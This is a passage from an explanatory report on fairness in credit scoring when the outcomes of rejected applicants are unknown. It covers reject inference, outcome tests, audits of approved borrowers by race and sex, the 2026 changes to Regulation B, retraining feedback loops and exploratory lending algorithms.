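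Women's World Banking followed the audits with a manual for lenders, *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference* (Mirpourian, 2024). The manual describes two methods but reports no experiments and no findings by gender. In the simpler method, the lender estimates each applicant's chance of approval, matches each rejected applicant with up to 15 approved borrowers who had a similar chance, and assigns the applicant the repayment outcome that most of those borrowers had. The lender discards rejected applicants who have no match.

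Mirpourian recommends this matching method for lenders that suspect their loan officers of bias, and states that it requires both overlap and the absence of hidden factors. Prejudice unrelated to repayment would satisfy the second condition, but prejudiced officers may also know things about applicants that help predict repayment. Like reclassification, the vote will make almost every rejected applicant look wrongly rejected where defaults are uncommon. The lender would not discover this problem when choosing the best version of the method, because it tests the versions on approved borrowers.

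The other method treats a wrongful rejection as a mislabelled record and trains a model to detect and correct such labels. It starts from a "clean" sample, which Mirpourian recommends creating by carefully checking 10% of the lender's applications. The lender can check an approved borrower's label against repayment, but it cannot verify a rejected applicant's label from the file, because the correct label depends on whether the applicant would have repaid.

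## American loan records: what audits of approved borrowers can show about race and sex

Women's World Banking had the files of rejected applicants, and its lenders knew which applicants were women. An auditor of an American lender may have records of only the loans the lender made, the payments on them, and the borrowers' names and addresses.

The economist Gary Becker suggested looking for discrimination in such records by comparing how loans to different groups perform, which economists call an outcome test. A lender that dislikes a group will accept only that group's safest applicants, so those loans should perform unusually well. If one group's loans perform worse than everyone else's, the lender apparently held that group to a lower standard.

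### Average borrowers and marginal borrowers

A lender's standard is the highest default risk it will accept, but its records give the average default rate of everyone it accepted. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's risk exactly. In group E, 600 applicants have a 2% risk, 300 have an 8% risk and 100 have a 14% risk. In group F, 500 have a 2% risk, 500 have an 8% risk and 100 have a 14% risk.

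| Highest risk the lender accepts | Default rate of E's borrowers | Default rate of F's borrowers | What the averages suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% in both groups | 4% | 5% | The lender favoured F |
| 14% in E, 8% in F | 5% | 5% | The lender treated both alike |

Both conclusions are wrong. With the same limit for everyone, F's borrowers default more often only because more of them are close to the limit. With a stricter limit for F, the averages happen to match. Economists call this problem inframarginality. Comparing the riskiest borrowers accepted from each group would give the right answer in both cases, but loan records don't identify them.

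An auditor can find these marginal borrowers if something makes a lender more lenient for a while without changing who applies. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson use bank examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend throughout their communities. Banks lend more just before an examination, particularly in the places the law covers. Suppose a bank normally makes 1,000 loans, of which 40 default, and before an examination makes 1,050, of which 46 default. The 50 extra loans add six defaults, so marginal borrowers default at a rate of 12%, three times the bank's usual 4%.

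Blattner and Nelson use this difference to measure how well lenders can tell applicants apart, since the two rates would be equal for a lender with no useful information. An auditor could also compare the marginal rates of two groups, as an outcome test requires.

### Profits by race and sex

Interest rates offer another way around the problem. If a lender charges each borrower a rate that exactly covers their risk, safe and risky borrowers bring the same expected return, so differences in the mix of the two no longer distort comparisons between groups. Coots and colleagues therefore compared the profit on loans instead of their default rates. The lender they studied automated both approval and pricing, and gave them data on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including every feature its risk model used.

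The lender had not asked borrowers their race or sex, so it estimated them. For race, it used a standard method that calculates probabilities from a person's surname and where they live. Someone with a 70% probability of being Black and a 30% probability of being White counted as 0.7 of a Black borrower and 0.3 of a White one. The lender estimated probabilities for sex from first names. Assigning each person to the most likely group instead gave much the same results.

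Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments, discounted to the date of the loan, equal the amount lent. Lending $1,000 and getting back $1,080 a year later is a return of 8%. The last two columns of the table show what would change if the lender's model used race and sex.

| Group | Return on loans | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
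|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 7.7% | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | about +1 point | little change |
| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 points | little change |

By this test, the lender charged Black borrowers and men less than their risk warranted. The result is more striking because the lender seeks more profit from riskier borrowers. Its average targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, yet their loans earned less.

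Coots and colleagues attribute the gaps at least partly to miscalibration. The lender withheld its risk score, so they relied on a rebuilt model, which underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The lender's actual interest rates show the same pattern. Among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White ones, and women less often than men.

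A model that doesn't use group membership is miscalibrated in this way when borrowers from different groups have the same files but default at different rates. Coots and colleagues mention one possible reason, that some borrowers have family and friends who can help them through a bad month, but they stress that there are many others.

Adding each borrower's estimated race and sex made the model well calibrated for every group, but barely improved its ranking of borrowers, with the AUC rising from 0.665 to 0.667. The change would also reduce lending to Black applicants, which most people would not expect from a correction for bias. Because the race estimates partly reflect where people live, the model may have picked up differences between neighbourhoods as well as race.

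The profit test has two limits. A lender that turned away half of its Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly would pass, so the audit is evidence only about prices, not approvals. Also, the loans from 2019 were still being repaid when the pandemic began, which may have affected some groups' ability to repay more than others'.

### When selection creates or hides a calibration gap

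The audit measured calibration among borrowers, which can differ from calibration among applicants. The odds of default among borrowers equal the odds among applicants multiplied by h, the chance that an applicant who would default gets a loan divided by the same chance for an applicant who would repay. If h differs between groups, a calibration gap can appear in the loan records when none exists among applicants, or be missing from the records when one does.

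The original version of the invented example shows how a false gap arises. A fifth of the applicants in each group would default, but staff could judge group A's applicants and not group B's. Of the 1,220 loans the lender made, 180 defaulted, so a model that didn't use group would give everyone a risk of 14.8%. The actual default rates were 11.1% for A's borrowers and 20% for B's, so the model would seem to overstate the risk for A and understate it for B.

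An outcome test would suggest that the lender had been lenient towards B, although it had approved only 50% of B's applicants who would have repaid, compared with 80% of A's. Adding group to the model, as Coots and colleagues did, would remove the apparent miscalibration, but only by making B's applicants look riskier than A's.

Selection can also hide a real difference in risk between groups. Suppose a fifth of applicants in one group would default and a third in another, though their files are identical. The lender approves half of the first group at random. In the second, it approves 60% of repayers and 30% of defaulters, because its staff know that group well. Among approved borrowers, both groups then have a default rate of 20%. A model trained on these borrowers would pass any calibration check on them but underestimate the risk of the second group's applicants by 13 percentage points.

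Staff cannot have caused the gaps at the audited lender, because a computer made the decisions and the auditors had all the features it used. Applicants' own choices might have contributed, since lower-risk borrowers often turn down the lender's offer. If safe Black applicants were more likely than safe White applicants with the same files to find a better offer elsewhere, the Black applicants who stayed would be riskier than their files implied. The model would then seem to underestimate the risk of Black applicants in general.

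Coots and colleagues tested whether shopping around explains the profit gaps. They trained a model on funded loans to predict a loan's return using the borrower's risk, the loan amount and the interest rate, then applied it to every approved applicant, as if nobody had declined an offer. The gaps remained. But this method gives people who declined the same predicted returns as similar people who accepted, which assumes that outcomes are missing at random (MAR). The test can therefore rule out shopping around as an explanation only where the shopping depends on recorded features.

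Loans to Black borrowers did earn less profit, whatever the cause. It is less certain that the lender offered Black applicants better terms than equally risky White applicants. The predicted changes in approval rates are even less certain, because they partly concern applicants the lender rejected.

### Why credit scores are noisier for some groups

Blattner and Nelson studied a different fault. A credit score can be right on average for a group but poor at distinguishing members who will default from those who will repay. They linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on their addresses, income and property. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, predicted default among people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2017. Like Coots and colleagues, they estimated race from names and addresses. They counted the quarter of applicants with the lowest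 estimated incomes as low-income.

To include declined applicants, they looked at how people repaid their other debts. An applicant counted as a defaulter after falling at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. Counting every late card payment would have identified more of the people who default on mortgages, but also many people who never do. Among approved applicants, whose mortgage payments they could see, this measure was closely related to mortgage default.

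The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants. Its R², the share of variation in default that the score explains, was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for low-income applicants. These gaps could exist without any noise, since AUC also falls when everyone in a group has a similar risk. Blattner and Nelson therefore built a model of mortgage lending that allows the groups to differ in their true risks, and used the bank examinations to estimate it. Assuming that both risk and noise follow a bell curve, they estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores.

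The choice of outcome may affect these figures too. Rejected applicants might have had more trouble paying their other debts if they had taken on a mortgage. Some missed payments never reach a credit bureau, and if this happens more often for one group, its scores will look less accurate than they are. Blattner and Nelson also counted applicants as rejected if they had no new mortgage within three quarters, which includes people who changed their minds. That would not affect the AUC gaps, which cover all applicants, but it could affect the estimates from the lending model.

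### How much better modelling could help

Blattner and Nelson tried two changes to credit models on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants, and neither narrowed the accuracy gap between groups much. They first trained a separate model for each group, in case credit files relate to default differently across groups. They then reweighted the data so that smaller groups counted for more, in case the model mostly fits the majority, which supplies most of the data. They used logistic regression and two machine-learning methods, with up to 219 features from credit reports.

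Minority and low-income applicants more often had short credit histories, few accounts, only one type of loan, or past defaults, and default is harder to predict from credit files like these. These differences explained about half of the accuracy gap between groups. The rest was concentrated among people with no record of default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders report some groups' missed payments less completely, or that some people's finances are harder to predict.

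Thin files are partly a result of missing outcomes, because people whom lenders turn away build up less of a repayment record. The next lender then has less information about them and may turn them away again. Blattner and Nelson describe this as a way for credit scoring to perpetuate unequal access. They estimate that making scores equally precise for every group would cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders would have done better to accept.

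### Two faults that need different remedies

Suppose that 20% of applicants in each of two groups would default. One group has detailed credit files, and a model sorts its members into two equal halves with risks of 5% and 35%. The other group has thin files, so the model gives everyone in it a risk of 20%. The model is calibrated for both groups. If the lender rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, it accepts 59% of the repayers in the first group and none in the second. Adding group to the model would change nothing, because the average prediction for each group is already right. The lender needs more information about people with thin files to tell which of them would repay.

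Noise can also help a group. If the cut-off were 25%, the lender would accept everyone with a thin file and only half of the others. Noise does the most harm to groups whose average applicant falls short of the standard, because it makes their good payers harder to identify.

Miscalibration is an error in the average prediction for a group. If people with thin files had a true default rate of 25% and the model predicted 20% for all of them, the lender could correct the error by raising each prediction to 25%. Its prices would then be accurate for the group as a whole, but it still couldn't tell which borrowers would repay.

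The two studies' findings about letting lenders use race are compatible. Coots and colleagues found that it removes miscalibration, and Blattner and Nelson found that it does little for accuracy. The audit supports both findings, since adding race and sex corrected the calibration without noticeably improving the AUC.

Noise and miscalibration are hard to tell apart in practice. In a group with noisy scores, some people get good scores partly by luck, so people with good scores default more often than their scores suggest. Blattner and Nelson showed with simulations that noise alone can produce the miscalibration researchers have found in commercial scores, if the groups' true risks differ. Less informative files could therefore partly explain why Black borrowers' risk was underestimated at the audited lender.

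### What Regulation B allows

American lenders' treatment of race and sex is subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exceptions are:

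- Mortgage lenders generally have to ask for race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor them.
- Many lenders to small businesses have to ask the same about the owners.
- Any lender may ask in order to test its own compliance with the Act, if it tells applicants that they need not answer and that the law forbids using the information against them.

The CFPB kept this ban when it revised other parts of the regulation in April 2026, but it reversed its position on disparate impact. Under this legal theory, a neutral policy can be discriminatory if it harms a protected group and the lender has no sufficient business reason for it. Regulation B had recognised such claims since the 1970s. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) concludes that the Act does not authorise them, because its wording refers to discrimination and not to the effects of a policy. Under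 the revised rule, a neutral criterion violates the regulation only if the lender uses it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

Courts may still decide otherwise. The Supreme Court has never ruled on disparate impact under this Act, though in 2015 it accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group sued to overturn the new rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* by Rouzer (2026), who works for an organisation that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts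 this as the second such suit. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing disparate impact claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Coots and colleagues published their audit before these changes and argued that the price gaps they found could amount to illegal disparate impact. Under the revised text, the same gaps would violate Regulation B only if the lender had intended them. The old test also gave lenders a legal reason to look for a fairer model that predicts equally well, as Coston and colleagues did with Commonwealth Bank's applications. Mortgage lenders still have that reason under the Fair Housing Act, and other lenders may have it under state laws.

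### Correcting for group without using group

These rules matter most when past approvals depended on group, because a lender then needs to know each applicant's group to correct its records. Lenders that make personal loans usually don't have this information. Even if they do, the CFPB's official commentary allows a credit score to use age but no other protected trait. It also bars lenders from using what they learn in a self-test to judge creditworthiness. These restrictions rule out the remedy that Coots and colleagues tested.

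It is less clear whether a lender may use race or sex only to reweight past borrowers and then score applicants on their other features. The score would contain no forbidden variable, but the lender would have changed it because of race or sex. Choosing a seemingly neutral feature to stand in for race would be riskier, because the regulation forbids proxies intended to advantage a group as well as those intended to disadvantage one.

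Lenders could estimate applicants' race and sex from their names and addresses, since this doesn't require asking them. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may do this to check their own compliance. The agency declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

Estimating people's group also removes less of the error than the accuracy of the estimates might suggest. In the earlier example of a model that leaves out group, 10% of one group would default and 30% of the other, and the lender had approved 90% of the first and 30% of the second. The pooled records gave a default rate of 15%, while knowing everyone's group gave the true 20%. Suppose the lender instead guesses each person's group and is right for 80% of the people in each. Its borrowers then have default rates of 11.5% and 21.4% in the two guessed groups. These average to 16.5%, so the guesses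 remove only about 30% of the error.

Mortgage lenders can measure the problem more easily because they record applicants' race and sex, but they can't use either in their scores. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a second rule, issued on 1 May 2026, that removes prices and reasons for denial from the data lenders have to collect on small-business loans. Reasons for denial help show whether outcomes are missing at random, since they record at least part of why a lender denied the loan.

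The revised regulation also removes one way to obtain the missing outcomes. Regulation B has long let lenders run special credit programmes for people who would otherwise not get loans, and repayment records from such a programme would show how members of a neglected group repay. Commercial lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

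Regulation B restricts efforts to reduce noise far less. Apart from protected traits and a few related subjects, a lender may ask for any information in connection with a loan, so it can collect data on rent payments or bank transactions from people with thin credit files. These data could help it identify the good payers among them, but would not show how the people it rejected in the past would have repaid.

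## Retraining on a lender's own approvals, and approving some rejected applicants to learn

Lenders regularly replace their credit models. As loans mature, a lender adds the new repayment records to the old ones and trains the next model on both. Only approved applicants produce these records, so each model's approvals determine which new outcomes the next model learns from. A mistake in one model can therefore persist in all the later ones.

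Retraining on a lender's own approvals corrects underestimates of risk but preserves overestimates. If a model underestimates the risk of one kind of applicant, the lender approves these people, sees the defaults and raises its estimate. If the model overestimates their risk, the lender rejects them and gets no evidence that the estimate was wrong.

Suppose 20% of applicants with thin files would default, and the lender rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. If its first records include 20 borrowers with thin files, there is about a 9% chance that seven or more of them default. The model then puts their risk at 35% or higher, and the lender stops approving thin files, so it gets no new repayment data to correct the estimate. With 200 early borrowers, the chance of an error this large is less than one in 1,000. Chance is therefore much more likely to shut out a small group than a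 large one.

### Ten rounds of retraining

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated a bank that retrains on its own approvals, using people whose outcomes they knew. The data covered 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, 31,389 customers of the Chinese online lender PPDai and 121,974 Lending Club loans from 2017. The simulated bank trains its first model on a random sample of 6,000 to 60,000 people. In each round it draws new applicants at random, approves those its latest model predicts will repay, and adds only those people to its training data. An "oracle" bank sees everyone's outcome.

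In most of the simulations, the bank's accuracy slipped slightly while its recall, the share of good payers whom the model approves, rose steadily. Recall rose because of how the records accumulate, though an outsider would conclude that the model was improving. Suppose the first sample contains 800 good payers and the model would wrongly reject 40 of them, a recall of 95%. The bank then approves 800 more good payers and never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Its records now contain 40 mistakes among 1,600 good payers, a recall of 97.5%, although the model is the same.

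Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, added reject inference to the retraining cycle. Using random forests and boosted trees on data from the same three sources, they compared seven strategies: the approved-only bank, the oracle, parcelling, fuzzy augmentation, twins, self-learning and simple extrapolation (their name for reclassification). They report that accuracy improves while recall collapses, so the bank seems to get better but becomes worse at screening out defaulters.

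This appears to contradict the 2025 result, but the two findings may use different definitions of recall. As a model approves more applicants, its recall of defaulters falls and its recall of good payers rises. The 2025 paper uses both definitions. In its text, recall refers to good payers, but one of its tables reports 82% accuracy and 37% recall on the Taiwanese data, which is possible only if recall refers to defaulters. *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) reports that reclassification had the highest accuracy and recall of all seven strategies in every experiment, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse.

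Scarone also reports the default rate in the training data after ten rounds. For the Taiwanese customers and boosted trees, it was 17.1% for the approved-only bank and 26.8% with reclassification, compared with 22.0% among all customers. In the 2025 figures for the same data and type of model, the model predicts default for about 12% of customers, and about two-thirds of them do default. The other 88% have a default rate of about 16%, so each round of approvals moves the training data's default rate towards 16%. Reclassification labels all of the rejected 12% as defaulters, including the third who would have repaid, which raises the rate to about 26%.

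Fuzzy augmentation and twins kept the rate in the training data close to 22%, and Scarone concludes that only these two methods keep the data representative. But the filled-in outcomes can still be wrong for particular people when the average is right, because fuzzy augmentation takes them from the model's own predictions. A rate of 17% also doesn't prove that the approved-only model is wrong, because the simulated bank approved applicants using only recorded features, so the outcomes are missing at random (MAR).

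The accuracy comparison is weak evidence too. The oracle was less accurate than the approved-only bank, which Scarone attributes to a harder learning task. A more likely explanation is that each model was tested on records gathered under its own strategy, as the counts in the 2025 paper imply. In that case, reclassified applicants are easy to predict because their labels come from an earlier version of the same model.

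A separate problem is that the Lending Club features probably include facts recorded after the loan began, such as payments received, which no lender has when someone applies. That would help explain why the 2025 models classified 97% of these loans correctly, while other researchers' models rank Lending Club borrowers only modestly better than chance.

### What a random draw reveals

A lender can break the cycle by approving some applicants whom its model would reject, which researchers call exploration. If it chooses them by lottery, their default rate is an estimate of the rate among all the applicants the model rejects:

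P(Y = 1 | X, model rejects, drawn) = P(Y = 1 | X, model rejects)

This is the one quantity that cannot be calculated from ordinary loan records. The equation holds whatever the staff know about the applicants, because that knowledge doesn't affect the lottery. But it requires that nobody overrides the draw and that the people drawn take the loan on the usual terms. If some decline because they have found a better offer, some outcomes will still be missing, though fewer than without the lottery.

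Groups C and D from the earlier fairness audit show how much a lender can learn from a lottery. Suppose new applicants arrive in the same numbers, and the lender uses the new model, which approves every strong file and rejects every thin one. The lender also approves a random 10% of thin files, which adds 32 loans in C and 80 in D. Half of the 80 borrowers in D repay. Because the lottery approves one in ten thin files, these 40 borrowers represent an estimated 400 applicants who would repay. Another 600 applicants in D with strong files repay, so the model alone approves 600 of an estimated 1,000 good payers, or 60%.

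Reweighting past borrowers gives an estimate of 60% for D's rate, whatever the true rate is. The lottery lends to 80 of D's 800 thin-file applicants. If 200, 400 or 600 of the 800 would repay, about 20, 40 or 60 of the 80 would, giving estimates of 75%, 60% or 50%. Sampling error is about five points either way for each group's rate and seven points for the 24-point gap between the groups. Without any thin-file loans, the lender would know only that D's rate was between 43% and 100%.

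Suppose each loan is for $1,000, and the lender earns $200 when a borrower repays and loses $500 when one defaults. A quarter of strong-file borrowers default, so the lender earns $25 per strong-file loan on average, or $48,000 on 1,920 loans. It loses $150 on the average thin-file loan, so the 112 loans in the lottery cost $16,800, about a third of the strong-file profit. Halving the sampling error would take four times as many lottery loans, which would cost more than the entire strong-file profit.

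Kozodoi and colleagues used randomly approved loans at Monedo only to test models. A lender that explores, by approving some applicants it would otherwise reject, also trains on these loans and weights each one by the number of rejected applicants it represents.

### Is 2% to 5% enough?

Scarone and Baeza-Yates varied the share of rejected applicants that their simulated bank approved anyway, from none to all. On the Taiwanese data with boosted trees, approving all of them lowered accuracy by 1.5% and raised their Kickout measure by 16%, according to Scarone. A lender that looked only at accuracy would therefore have no reason to approve these applicants.

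Their Kickout differs from the earlier measure of the same name. It is the share of rejected applicants who would default minus the share who would repay, so it ranges from 1 if all of them would default to −1 if all would repay. It ignores the defaulters a lender approves, so a bank that rejected only one applicant, who would have defaulted, would score 1.

They conclude that approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants is enough to diagnose how far the cycle has distorted the data, at almost no cost. This is plausible for their bank. Suppose 10,000 people like the Taiwanese customers apply and the model rejects about 1,200, two-thirds of whom would default. Approving 5% of those rejected means making 60 loans. On the terms above, the bank would lose about $16,000 on them, or 2% of its profit, and could estimate the default rate among rejected applicants to within 12 percentage points. Approving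 2% means making 24 loans, with an error of up to 19 percentage points.

That is accurate enough to show that the model mostly rejects the right people, but too rough to show whether it misjudges a small group among them. It is cheap mainly because this bank approves 88% of applicants. Lenders that reject most applicants, or earn thin margins on those they approve, would pay much more for the same percentage.

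### Exploring under a cap on bad loans

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, designed an algorithm that limits the losses in each round. It sorts applicants by their features and group into familiar kinds, for which the lender has seen enough outcomes, and unfamiliar ones. A model trained on reweighted records decides on the familiar kinds. It must keep the share of bad loans among its approvals below a cap, α₁, which is lower than the lender's overall cap, α. The gap between the two caps pays for exploration:

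unfamiliar applicants approved = familiar applicants approved × (α − α₁) / (1 − α)

If α is 15% and α₁ is 7.5%, the lender can add 88 unfamiliar applicants to 1,000 familiar ones. Even if all 88 default, along with 75 of the familiar ones, the default rate across the 1,088 loans is 15%.

The lender uses a weighted lottery to choose which unfamiliar applicants to approve. It can give them all the same chance, favour those the current model predicts are safe, or also favour groups that make up more of the unfamiliar applicants. Every unfamiliar applicant must have some chance of approval. A kind of applicant becomes familiar once the lender has seen enough of their outcomes. The lender can also require similar approval rates between groups among familiar applicants, though this rule alone can leave the residual unfairness that Kallus and Zhou describe.

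Keswani and colleagues tested the algorithm on census records of about 251,000 Californians, 93% of them White and 7% Black, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for repayment. They also used the German credit data, which cover 1,000 borrowers, 31% of them women. On the census data, the algorithm ran for 40 rounds with a 15% cap, a gain of 200 for each good approval and a loss of 500 for each bad one. The table gives average revenue per round in thousands and the gap in equal opportunity between groups in percentage points.

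| Method | Census: revenue | Census: gap by race | German: revenue | German: gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, no fairness rule | 71.5 | 8 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Exploration weighted by group | 74.7 | 7 | 9.4 | 8 |
| Exploration weighted by group, plus similar approval rates | 74.1 | 6 | 8.8 | 6 |
| Similar approval rates, no exploration | 71.1 | 11 | 8.7 | 6 |
| Trained on everyone's outcomes, no fairness rule | 75.7 | 12 | 9.7 | 15 |

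On the census data, exploration narrowed the gap and brought revenue close to that of a model trained on every outcome. On the German data, it did no better than a fairness rule without exploration. The differences are uncertain because the reported standard errors are about 12 for revenue on the census data with exploration, and 4 to 8 points for the gaps. The approval rate for good payers rose over time in both racial groups and for both sexes.

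The cap matters. Two of three earlier exploration methods lost money on the census data. One of the two had the smallest gap of all, two points, but it made many bad approvals in the early rounds, so a lender might abandon it before it paid off.

Neither dataset tests much of what makes lending difficult. The census data record incomes instead of loan outcomes, and the German data leave out everyone the bank rejected. Keswani and colleagues also drew 500 German borrowers with replacement in each round, so the same 1,000 people kept applying. They assume that every outcome is known before the next round, but a three-year loan may take three years to settle. Their proof that the algorithm approaches the best possible model requires more applicants per round as the number of distinct kinds of file grows. At a lender with as many features as Monedo, almost every applicant's file would be unique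 unless the lender grouped similar files together.

### When decisions change the applicants

In these simulations, a lending decision does not change anyone's chance of repaying. In practice, a borrower who repays builds a credit history, one who defaults damages it, and a rejected applicant may have nothing new to show when they next apply. A rule that treats groups equally in one round may therefore lead to inequality between them later.

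*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proposes SELLF, an algorithm for this situation that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. The policy gives each applicant a probability of approval, and a random draw decides whether to approve them. A second model, trained on the reweighted records of everyone approved so far, predicts how rejected applicants would have repaid. Training penalises the policy when the measured gap between groups exceeds half of the allowed gap, which leaves room for errors in the predictions. A second penalty grows as rejected applicants become less like anyone the lender has approved, which pushes the policy to keep approving some applicants of every kind.

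The lending test uses two groups whose starting credit scores come from real FICO data, simplified to a scale of 1 to 10. A borrower's score rises by one after repayment and falls by one after default, and a rejected applicant's score stays the same. The lender gains 0.2 from each repaid loan and loses 0.8 on each default, so it loses money unless at least 80% of borrowers repay.

A policy trained only for profit left a gap of 38 points in equal opportunity. Three existing algorithms meant to limit such gaps left gaps of 30, 37 and 41 points because they measured fairness on approved applicants, where the gap is always zero. With access to every outcome, one of the three cut its gap to 5 points. SELLF reached 3 points without that access.

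This fairness reduced profit by about three-fifths. Excluding the 1,000 units of money each lender started with, which the reported totals include, the profit-only policy earned about 625 and SELLF about 246. The algorithm that saw every outcome earned only 157. A version of SELLF that refuses anyone whose approval probability is below 25% earned 326, with a gap of 5 points. This version violates the overlap assumption behind the theory, but it is closer to what a lender might accept.

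More approvals did not always help. In a separate test that compared how often the policy's decisions were correct for each group, the strongest pressure to approve people produced the largest gap between groups. The policy approved too many people when the groups were not equally likely to repay.

SELLF also needs 500,000 simulated decisions to learn its policy. A real lender would have to make those decisions on real applicants, and the paper acknowledges that deploying a policy to train it may be infeasible where the consequences are serious.

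### Who pays for the information

The most obvious objection to exploration is the lender's losses, which a cap or a small lottery can limit. The lender could also approve only people just below the cut-off, as Women's World Banking proposed in Mexico. That is cheaper, but it provides no repayment data on the applicants the model ranks lowest.

The harm to borrowers is harder to limit. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) points out that a client who defaults becomes less creditworthy, so approving more people from a disadvantaged group can hurt that group over time. Keswani and colleagues accept that a loan someone cannot repay can damage their finances and severely lower their credit score. Favouring applicants with a low predicted risk of default reduces this danger but does not remove it. By contrast, the 2025 paper by Scarone and Baeza-Yates counts people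 who defaulted on loans as "benefited", and counts only refused applicants who would have repaid as harmed.

Both kinds of harm occur, and which is greater depends on how much a default hurts the borrower. In SELLF's simulation, an applicant with more than a 50% chance of repaying can expect a higher score from getting the loan, but the lender loses money below 80%. Approving applicants between those two figures to learn whether they repay therefore helps them on average, at the lender's expense. If a default lowered the score by three points instead of one, the applicant's break-even point would be 75%, leaving only the range from 75% to 80%. Smaller loans would do less damage, but the lender would also learn less from them, because people who repay a small loan may default on a large one.

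Exploration also exposes groups unequally to default, because it lends to people the model rejects. In the lottery for groups C and D, 16 of C's 1,440 applicants (1.1%) default on an exploratory loan, compared with 40 of D's 1,600 (2.5%). An equal number in each group repay a loan they would not otherwise have received. Later applicants benefit only if the lender changes its rule, and here it would have no commercial reason to, since loans to people with thin files lose money.

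A cap on a lender's overall share of bad loans does not cap the share within each group. Suppose one group has 200 of the 1,000 familiar approvals in the earlier example, with 15 defaults, and all 88 exploratory loans go to that group. If all 88 defaulted, the group's default rate would be 36% while the lender stayed within its 15% cap.

To estimate default rates equally precisely, a lender must explore a larger share of applicants in a small group than in a large one, because precision depends mainly on the number of loans. If D were a tenth of its size, a 10% lottery would yield eight thin-file loans, and the estimated default rate would be uncertain by about 35 percentage points either way. To get 80 loans in one round, the lender would have to approve every thin file, and 40 of the group's 160 applicants would default. It could spread the loans over ten rounds, but the economy and the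 applicants might change in the meantime. Under Regulation B, an American lender making personal loans usually could not explore at a higher rate among applicants of one race or sex.

A lender needs fewer exploratory loans to decide whether to approve a group than to measure fairness precisely. If each repaid loan gains $200 and each default loses $500, lending is profitable only if fewer than 29% of borrowers default. If 15 of 30 thin-file borrowers default, the true rate is probably between 32% and 68%, so the lender can already conclude that these loans lose money. Stopping there would spare more applicants from default, but the lender's estimate of D's equal opportunity rate would be much less precise than with 80 loans.
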